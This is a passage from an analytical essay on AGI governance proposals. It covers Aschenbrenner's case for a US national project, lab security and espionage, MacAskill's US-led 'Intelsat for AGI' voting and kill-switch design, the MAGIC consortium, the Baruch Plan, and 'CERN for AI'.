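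The lead also depends on what the US government does. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, notes that the government has loosened export controls. Dubach finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Kannegieter (2024) argued that the assumptions behind the expectation of AGI by 2027 needed more scrutiny. If AGI is much further away, today's gap of several months may be a poor guide to who will lead when it arrives.

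### Spies and Chinese staff

The United States gains little from leading in AI if others can steal its labs' work. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) claim that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose" until the labs improve their security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators.

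Model weights and the ideas used in training are both targets for theft. Some of these ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. Several of the proposed defences would make a lab a much less pleasant place to work. Staff would face intensive background checks and continuous monitoring, and might have to hand over their personal phones for review. Researchers would preferably work in new buildings far from any city.

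The report's claims about Chinese nationals are its most sensitive and among its least documented. According to its summary, they make up a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs. The main evidence is a statement by an unnamed senior researcher at one lab that well over half of the researchers were foreign-born and "a pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. That is plausible given how many AI researchers took their first degrees in China, but it is an estimate rather than a count.

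Harris and Harris also describe how Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people through relatives in China, starting with limits on healthcare or careers and escalating to imprisonment. In one story, Chinese students panicked during a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory, supposedly because they had to check in with Beijing at set times and feared for their families if they did not. A resident assistant told counterintelligence staff, and a former official told Harris and Harris, so the story is at least third-hand. It is also about students rather than lab employees.

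Their public cases are more solid, but most involve hackers. A Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft encryption key. The clearest insider case is that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. Spying often stays secret, so the small number of public cases does not show that it is rare. But readers cannot check the report's strongest claims, and many of its details are redacted.

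A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a security flaw would have let any employee copy model weights unnoticed. This example suggests limiting who can copy the weights, which would protect against thieves whatever their nationality, including Americans. Harris and Harris don't propose excluding foreigners. They call Chinese researchers "invaluable" to American technology and want a faster way to vet and hire people from abroad. They also say that China puts pressure on some American citizens of Chinese origin, whom a rule based on citizenship would miss.

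If it is right to assume that China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets, secrecy cannot explain why American models have stayed ahead. Anthropic's explanation, that China lacks chips, fits better.

Supporters of a single national project argue that it would leak less because fewer people would have access. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. But putting everything in one place gives an enemy one target. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large AI data centre. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that all nations share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists, so a country does not have to do this alone.

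### One chain of command

Aschenbrenner also supports a government project because someone will have to make very hard decisions quickly. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in a new AI system. They are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A group of rival companies or governments might still be arguing when the decision was due. He also thinks no private chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon ever made.

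A single chain of command would be faster, but fewer people could stop a mistake. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours but was badly suited to the problem that apparently worried officials, though this is only one case. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

The government could control the labs without buying them. Aschenbrenner expects a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps with a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state. Some researchers expect a more gradual process, which they call "soft nationalisation". The government could place liaison officers in a lab, require security clearances, approve large training runs or customers, take a board seat, or hold a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions.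 Each step might look like ordinary regulation or contracting, but together they could give officials most of the power of ownership. This would be much easier than buying Google, and the companies could keep competing.

In 2026, officials controlled access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without owning either company or waiting for Congress to pass a new law. A future administration could go further in the same way.

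The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows why people disagree about government control of AI. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could say that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses a weapon. A critic could reply that the government tried to punish a company for insisting on a limit that protected Americans from mass surveillance.

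The dispute is also awkward for Anthropic's position. In its May paper, the company wrote that responsibility for shaping advanced AI should rest with "democratically elected governments", but three months earlier it had refused the demands of such a government. The two positions are consistent only if democracy means more than doing what the elected government wants, and includes courts, laws and the freedom to refuse its demands.

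### Can we assume that American control would be democratic?

One can argue that democracies would use AGI better without assuming that Americans have better values. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a free society can notice its mistakes and change course. A dictator with superintelligence might never have to change course, and the dictatorship could become permanent if obedient robots replaced the police and soldiers. Anthropic gives a similar warning and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control the population.

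This is a strong argument against letting the Chinese government dominate AI. But robots programmed to obey an American president would be just as dangerous. Aschenbrenner trusts the US government with superintelligence partly because he believes American generals would refuse illegal orders, and that protection disappears if machines replace the soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a very small group could use AI to seize power "even in established democracies".

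Harris and Harris want safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person could use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would have to be involved "regardless of the Administration". He relies on the constitution, the courts and Congress, which have limited presidents for more than two centuries. He was presumably contrasting them with OpenAI's unusual governance, which failed the first time it was tested. Defenders can add that the United States still has independent courts and competitive elections, which China lacks. That is a good reason to prefer American control to Chinese control, but a weaker reason to think American control would be safe, especially if officials automated the army before Congress had decided whose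 orders the machines should follow.

Even if the United States remained fully democratic, its government would answer only to Americans. What makes one country more secure can make others less so, because they can't be sure how it will use its power. Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. He thinks such a lead might even be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, though Fearon doubts this. A Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to race, or to sabotage American data centres before it was too late.

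*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the danger it describes. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting what will happen, but he also wrote about what China would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI. If China had not yet started to race in 2024, loud American calls to win might have helped prompt it to start. It is hard to know how much difference one essay made, since Chinese leaders could also see American models improving.

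Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous AI. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power. But the Soviet Union also backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American dominance does not explain the treaty. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it could not persuade India and Pakistan to join or prevent their nuclear tests in 1998. The timing of the AGI offer is also a problem, because China would receive it just as it was losing the ability to punish the United States for breaking its promises. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous" around then.

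One commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the main disagreement is whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent dictatorship. People disagree partly about how likely each outcome is and partly about values. Someone might accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid a permanent dictatorship, while someone else might think that surviving under one at least leaves some hope. People also disagree about how much say foreigners should have, and better estimates of China's progress won't settle that. A Kenyan could share Aschenbrenner's view of the Chinese government and still not want Washington to have that much power over Kenya.

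## How would a US-led international AGI project work?

In January 2026, William MacAskill proposed that the United States and eight allies build AGI together and restrict frontier training everywhere else. The United States would have 52% of the votes and make most decisions by itself. Its partners would have real influence over only a few decisions, such as when to release a model. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

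*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of seven pieces from Forethought, argues mainly that an international project could bring most of its benefits even if other countries shared in only a few decisions. Washington would be more likely to accept such a project, and it would be less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The writers mostly regard the series as unfinished and don't plan to continue it.

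### Members, outsiders and the limit on training

The founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on, for example the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules, but the companies would get no votes.

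MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, so that China is more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories. He admits his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the United States might not accept a broader one.

Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. This system is closer to licensing than to a ban, and is meant to stop anyone but the project from starting an intelligence explosion.

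In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that projects should hold back only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and speed up helpful ones such as forecasting. He isn't sure this is technically possible. One difficulty is that AI research involves a lot of programming, which is also one of the most useful things a model can do for ordinary businesses.

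The project would pay AI companies to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the paying shareholders covered that sum in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the other eight founders together about $170 billion.

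Such large training runs would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill is willing to accept this because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop if something looked dangerous, without being overtaken.

Countries that stayed out could remain "in good standing" if they didn't attack members or train large models without permission. They would get a small part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other non-members out of AI-related trade.

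The plan reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If every country qualified, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9%. MacAskill doesn't say how the smaller founders would divide their 15%, but an equal split would give New Zealand about 1.9%, roughly twice India's share. India would also have to buy shares to sit on the board, which is open only to countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment.

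### What could 52% of the votes do?

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are in proportion to shares. Under Forethought's draft treaty, most decisions need a simple majority and major decisions need two-thirds, or 66.67%. If every share carried a vote, the results would be:

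| Countries in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails by 14.67 points |
| United States and the other four Five Eyes countries* | 59.5% | Passes | Fails by 7.17 points |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes by 0.33 points |
| All founders except Britain* | 65.1% | Passes | Fails by 1.54 points |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

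*If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally.

The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision it opposed. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.67 percentage points of the vote, or about 31% of the other countries' votes. The other countries could block a major decision only by casting more than 33.33 of their 48 percentage points against it.

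Major decisions include which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, and how to limit the values and instructions that developers train into the AI. One limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members would also need a two-thirds majority to exclude a would-be member, decide whether an outsider is in good standing, enforce the rules, or amend the treaty.

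The list does not include the budget or the choice of managers, so the United States could apparently decide both alone. The choice of managers matters because a manager who controls what the board is told can also influence its major decisions.

A reader of the proposal was right that the United States could decide most things against the wishes of everyone else, and that a small group of rich countries could decide the rest. The reader also objected that Five Eyes would have 67% of the votes and could run a "permanent world dictatorship", but all nine founders together would hold that 67%.

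A more serious problem is that companies can buy shares but cannot vote. MacAskill doesn't specify whether a two-thirds majority means two-thirds of all shares or only of those with votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass even major decisions alone. The same could happen at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%.

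It is also unclear whether countries that receive free shares without joining can vote with them. If they can't, and nobody else has bought in yet, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%. MacAskill probably intends a fixed 52%, since he writes that the United States gets that share of the votes, but the treaty would need to make this explicit.

The main part of his proposal also includes a better safeguard, which would require major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need at least five other founders to agree, however the project counted shares, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule would be worth more to the smaller founders than a few extra percentage points of the shares, but the draft treaty leaves it out, perhaps by mistake.

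Voting by financial contribution is unusual but not new. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that about 20% of international organisations after the Second World War used some form of weighted voting. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of the vote to amend its rules, and the United States is the only member with enough votes to veto a change alone. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. By contrast, the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, apparently lost the United States as a member because it would not adopt weighted voting.

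These examples suggest that some rich countries will accept a small share. However, developing countries have opposed weighted voting since the 1960s, and most of these cases involve lending or natural resources rather than control of a potentially dominant technology. The overview is also rough, since it took about 20 hours and drew much of its information from conversations with language models.

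### What happened to the original Intelsat?

Forethought's history of Intelsat, by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States shared its satellite technology even though it could have built a network alone. The US had a large technical lead, and no ally had seriously pressured it to share.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he agreed to both. American officials wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread there, and imposing the network on other countries would have been poor propaganda. They also needed those countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

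Officials were also worried about AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international calls and was planning its own network. That network would probably have served the profitable routes between the United States and Europe and neglected poorer countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to develop a global system with other nations. COMSAT managed that system and hired other firms to build the satellites, much as MacAskill's project would hire an AI lab.

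The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The American total included long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii, and the United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%.

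Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

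At first, the United States needed about 31% of the other countries' votes to pass an important decision, almost the same proportion as in MacAskill's plan.

The Europeans had considered building a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. Talks began in February 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition until 1979. They also created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

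Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries could then get cheaper services elsewhere, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American government's reason for supporting Intelsat. It became a private company in 2001.

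### Where does the comparison fail?

MacAskill also wants an interim treaty, with permanent arrangements no later than five years after AGI arrives, but renegotiation would probably be much harder for AGI than it was for Intelsat. Intelsat's smaller members could wait because they expected to be in a stronger position later. Members of an AGI project might be in a far weaker position, since the United States could by then have systems that made it much less dependent on them. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. Allies should therefore be wary of accepting a weak position in the first treaty in return for a promise of a better one.

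The allies have more bargaining power today than they did in 1964. The United States did not need European technology to launch satellites, but its AI companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. The allies could lose this power if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to reach AGI.

Separating civilian from military work would also be much harder for an AGI project than it was for Intelsat. Armed forces had their own satellite systems, so Intelsat could run a mostly civilian network. Even then, American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from military projects. The same AGI, however, could answer customers' questions, plan a battle and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

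The companies would also be harder to deal with. The American government had a monopoly on rockets and had paid for much of the early satellite research, while private companies own most AI chips and the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic already have large businesses that depend on training better models. A lab that did not win the project's contract would need the project's permission for future large training runs, and would presumably lobby against the treaty. MacAskill proposes letting companies buy shares, partly to make the plan more acceptable to them.

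### Why this plan, and why might Washington agree?

MacAskill compares his plan with three alternatives. He thinks a US-only government project would be quicker and less bureaucratic, but more likely to end in an AI-enabled dictatorship and less likely to share its benefits. He thinks regulated private companies would innovate more and leave power less centralised, but might race one another and have weaker security. He considers a UN-led project more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible. He also expects it to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and thinks it might get stuck in the Security Council.

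He tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. His main worries are that nobody has tried such an arrangement, that bureaucrats might make bad decisions, and that the project would concentrate power more than private development would.

One reader thought he was too worried about the last of these, because a single company could also pull ahead of the others, and the chief executives of AI labs may have more in common with one another than the leaders of nine countries do. This is a fair point about who would make the decisions. But a government can still regulate a company or break it up, while the project could become what Forethought calls a de facto world government, with no authority above it.

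MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would produce only a modest speed-up, and that companies would work out how to control AI for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, there is less need for a monopoly that can slow AI development.

The plan would benefit the United States because other countries would share the cost, and it could help the country secure its supply of chips and perhaps stop the best ones from going to China. The United States might also recruit better researchers. Some foreigners may become reluctant to help build AGI if the result is complete American dominance, and some Americans may not want to work on a purely national project, especially under a president they dislike.

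Other countries could also make threats. The chipmaking countries could withhold equipment or sell it to China, and any large economy could close its market to American AI. Governments could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. That would give foreign researchers' home countries some power over the labs that they lack today, though a ban would be hard to enforce against someone who has settled in California. MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but he thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that they could lose everything.

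American support for the project would depend heavily on whether the country's leaders expect an intelligence explosion. If they think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing costs is a bigger part of the appeal. MacAskill considers this the more likely case, but it gives them little reason to shut down a successful private industry. If they expect an explosion, they might agree to much larger sacrifices, but they would also have more reason to keep AGI for themselves. MacAskill responds that the United States would give up little, since it would still control most decisions. That makes American agreement more likely, but only because other countries would get so little control.

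Timing could be a problem too. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years, from August 1962 to August 1964, which was quick by diplomatic standards. One possible response if warning comes late is in another note in Forethought's series, which proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses agreed thresholds and call other nations together to draft treaties. A month seems very short for deciding who controls superintelligence, unless governments have done most of the work beforehand.

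Belfield's plan for an allied joint venture is more gradual. It would start with a pilot, use the results to decide how fast to increase investment, and only later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Governments could find out whether they work well together before committing a trillion dollars. But private labs would continue racing in the meantime, and one might reach AGI before the merger.

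### Could the other members stop an American takeover?

If the project built AGI and an American president ordered officials to seize it, the other members could not pass a resolution to punish the United States. They might have 48% of the votes, but enforcement is a major decision that needs two-thirds, so their protection would have to come from the hardware.

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. He concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States broke the treaty, it might then lose part of its computing power but would keep the chips it owned.

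A kill switch would also have to work if the government hosting the data centre tried to disable the switch. For example, American soldiers could enter a data centre in Texas and cut its outside communications. The switch could perhaps shut the chips down automatically if contact were lost, but an ordinary network failure might then stop the whole project. If any one of the nine leaders could use the switch alone, a hostile government could trigger it by hacking or blackmailing just one of them.

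As a separate safeguard, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder one piece of the key, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders and a two-thirds threshold, any six pieces would unlock the weights, but five would reveal nothing about the key. The United States would therefore need five partners to open a stored copy.

This works well for a file in storage. But a data centre normally needs the weights in usable form to train or run a model, and officials who controlled the building might be able to copy them then. Special chips that keep data encrypted during use could make copying harder, but they would need to withstand a government with physical possession of the machines, plenty of time and excellent engineers. MacAskill proposes splitting up the weights only "if technically feasible".

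The newsletter post *AI #132 Part 2* expresses doubt that any government would keep a promise not to take over AGI. The post seems to be discussing Nick Bostrom's proposal to leave AGI with widely owned companies, but the objection also applies to a US-led international project. It cites the US government's recent treatment of the chipmaker Intel as evidence that the government will break norms and take things even in normal times. A treaty would make a seizure politically harder, but it might not be enough if a president thought that seizing AGI would bring permanent military dominance.

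The partners' 48% of the votes would restrain the United States only while it still needed them or feared what they could do. While that lasted, the safeguards could also be useful. If officials needed weeks to defeat the kill switches and recover the weights, other governments, Congress and the project's own staff would have some time to object. In a purely national project, there might be no such delay, because the president might already have access to the weights.

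A smaller member would find it much harder to cheat. If the Netherlands secretly trained a very large model, the other members could stop its access to frontier chips and AI-related trade. But the Netherlands could hold back chipmaking machines, which would hurt the project unless it already had enough chips. MacAskill doesn't explain how a member could leave or what would happen to its piece of the weights. If four of the nine founders left and took their pieces, the other five could not unlock the model.

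A member might also let secrets leak. One reader of the Intelsat history thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading among so many countries, and that this alone could make a joint project undesirable. Forethought replied that a small membership and strict security rules would help, that members need not share everything, and that some spread might be good because it reduces the concentration of power. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build or publish rival models. All this would reduce the risk, but spies would still have nine governments to target instead of one.

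### How would China respond?

The plan invites China to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Even if China bought all the available shares (23%) and received its part of the reserve, it would have about 24% of the votes. It would need more than 9 more percentage points to block a major decision. The nine founders could outvote it on everything, including changes to the treaty.

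China would have to stop large independent training runs and accept inspections. In return, it would get this limited influence, profits, the right to buy frontier chips and a promise to respect its sovereignty. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group is a concession to Beijing, but a Chinese official might still reasonably ask who would enforce the promise after the project had built superintelligence.

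China could instead refuse and build its own project. The Soviet Union did this in 1971, when it set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, but Intersputnik stayed small because Soviet satellite technology lagged and most of the country's long-distance communications were domestic. China would be a much stronger competitor. Its best models are probably only months behind America's, and it could offer them to countries that the project had cut off from AI trade. Some countries might rather buy Chinese AI than follow rules they did not help write.

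MacAskill's plan to fund training runs up to ten times larger than normal could make a race with China worse, because the Chinese government would see them as an attempt to win before China could catch up. If the plan worked, the project would have time to be careful, but until then China would have a strong reason to steal the model weights or sabotage the data centres.

Another reader raised the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. The reader thought it failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun. MacAskill's plan avoids part of that problem because it can start without China, since the nine founders are not racing one another to build AGI. But China would then have to decide whether to trust a project that its main rival had set up and that gave China no veto.

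## How would a single global AGI laboratory work?

Some researchers want the world's governments to set up one laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Training a comparable model elsewhere would be illegal. In milder versions, several countries and companies would pool their work, but outsiders could still compete. Both kinds are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, though the strict version more closely resembles a 1946 American plan for atomic energy.

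### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that states create a single secure facility by treaty. It would hire leading researchers from around the world, and nobody else could train a model with more than a set number of operations. They suggested 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's plan. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and check that other members did the same. They would also stop exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

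Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper written for the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, divided AI development into three tiers:

| Computing used in training | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Below a "danger threshold" | Anyone |
| Between the two thresholds | Companies that convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low |
| Above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ operations | Only MAGIC |

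The middle tier might be almost as strict as the top one. A company might have to show that its system could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to provide such evidence.

MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the limits, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that used to need 81 times as many. To hold capabilities where they were, MAGIC would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which would affect many more ordinary projects. A limit on training also would not affect powerful open-weight models that people had already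 downloaded.

The laboratory would move slowly. It would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make versions that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would gradually build more capable ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be narrow systems for problems such as finding new medicines, and all members would get the results. Members would later share the profits from general-purpose AI, though Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing them. MacAskill's project would instead try to get far ahead quickly.

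Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore, with background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" for scientists. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects. Recruiters would try to balance nationalities, but security might limit who could see the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up frontier AI and join the consortium, yet have no citizens with access to that research.

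### What the plan leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether governments would agree to MAGIC, or which laws governments would need to enforce the ban. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoriums and build a treaty on them. They think cloud companies could do the domestic monitoring because these companies already track the size of customers' training runs. That would not be enough for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

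Neither paper specifies how members would vote or who would appoint the director. This is a large gap in a plan for the world's most powerful laboratory, and it makes MAGIC much harder to judge than MacAskill's proposal.

Under Miotti's timetable, one major country would cap training and develop a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. Officials would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Most of the main AI powers were to sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but they did not. Miotti also cited polls in which 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74% wanted the government to keep AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. None of the poll questions he listed was about a shared laboratory, and a watchdog could exist without one.

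Miotti's recent campaigning puts the ban first. In September 2026, his *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called for governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, starting with agreements between pairs of countries. He also welcomed a bill introduced that month by the British MP Alex Sobel, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Such a ban is close to MAGIC's moratorium, but if it has no exceptions, governments needn't decide who would run an exempt laboratory. However, a ban offers poorer countries only safety, whereas MAGIC was also supposed to attract them with a share of the benefits.

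### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, less than a year after it bombed Hiroshima, the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, including uranium mining and the production of bomb material. It would license and inspect the rest. It would also do research, so that its inspectors understood the technology well enough to catch cheats. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto.

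The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that countries should instead ban atomic weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto. It expected the United States and its allies to have a majority on the new authority, and it saw foreign ownership and inspection of its mines and factories as interference in its economy. It was also secretly building a bomb, with help from spies in the American programme. The Americans kept making bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific that July.

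The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government seriously expected a deal, but each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the commission's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

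Under the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), American companies would have to stop large training runs before the US government could be sure that China had no hidden data centre. China would have to accept inspection and limits on its companies while the United States still had better models and more chips. The ban would not bind a country that could veto penalties, but both countries might refuse to join without a veto.

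In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Miles Brundage accepts that his plan for a CERN for AI resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way. But he points out that private companies developed AI, whereas the atomic bomb came from a military project, so governments may find it easier to treat AI as civilian technology. He also thinks AI's supply chain is easier to control, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the machines needed for the best chips.

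The supply chain is a better reason for hope than the private origins of AI, which are less reassuring now that the US military uses the companies' models. However, American officials were overconfident about a similar advantage in the 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but they took four, partly because they had more access to uranium than he believed.

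### Why CERN is an awkward model

European governments founded CERN near Geneva in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. More than 20 states now pay for it. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, over 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council but has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

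CERN is an appealing model for a global AGI laboratory because former enemies have worked together there for decades, and its status as an international organisation gives it some protection from political pressure. But CERN's founding convention limits it to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", and it does no military work and publishes its results. If a laboratory published the weights of an AGI, any army or criminal with enough chips could use it.

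CERN does not have a monopoly on particle colliders. The United States, China and Japan have all run their own. Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC's exclusivity with CERN's control of its own collider, but controlling one machine is very different from banning everyone else from building one. CERN also does not have to compete with companies for its main work, because nobody expects discoveries such as the Higgs boson to make money, whereas an AI laboratory's main output could be worth trillions of dollars.

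CERN's own AI work is much more modest than building AGI. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Mistral to build Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. A CERN official said the model should serve the whole physics community, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The project fits CERN's traditions well.

The phrase "CERN for AI" also causes confusion because people use it for many different things. Two people may think they agree when one wants a library of safety tests and the other wants a world monopoly. Chatham House discusses a version that would study the safety of other developers' models without building the most capable ones itself. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) wants scientists to respond together to AI's growing role in research, and some European politicians want a laboratory that would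 make Europe less dependent on American companies. Darryl Wright, in a course project on AI governance, warned that the comparison with CERN could make people wrongly believe they know how to build such an institution.

### Hassabis's wish

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and described an "international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology was for. In another interview, he said that this approach might take one or two decades longer, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*. Meanwhile, people could benefit from specialised systems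 such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes.

The journalist Robert Wright, in a newsletter excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that Hassabis risked little by saying this, since nobody expected all his competitors to agree. Hassabis added that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He has not explained who would own the laboratory or what would happen to a company that refused to join.

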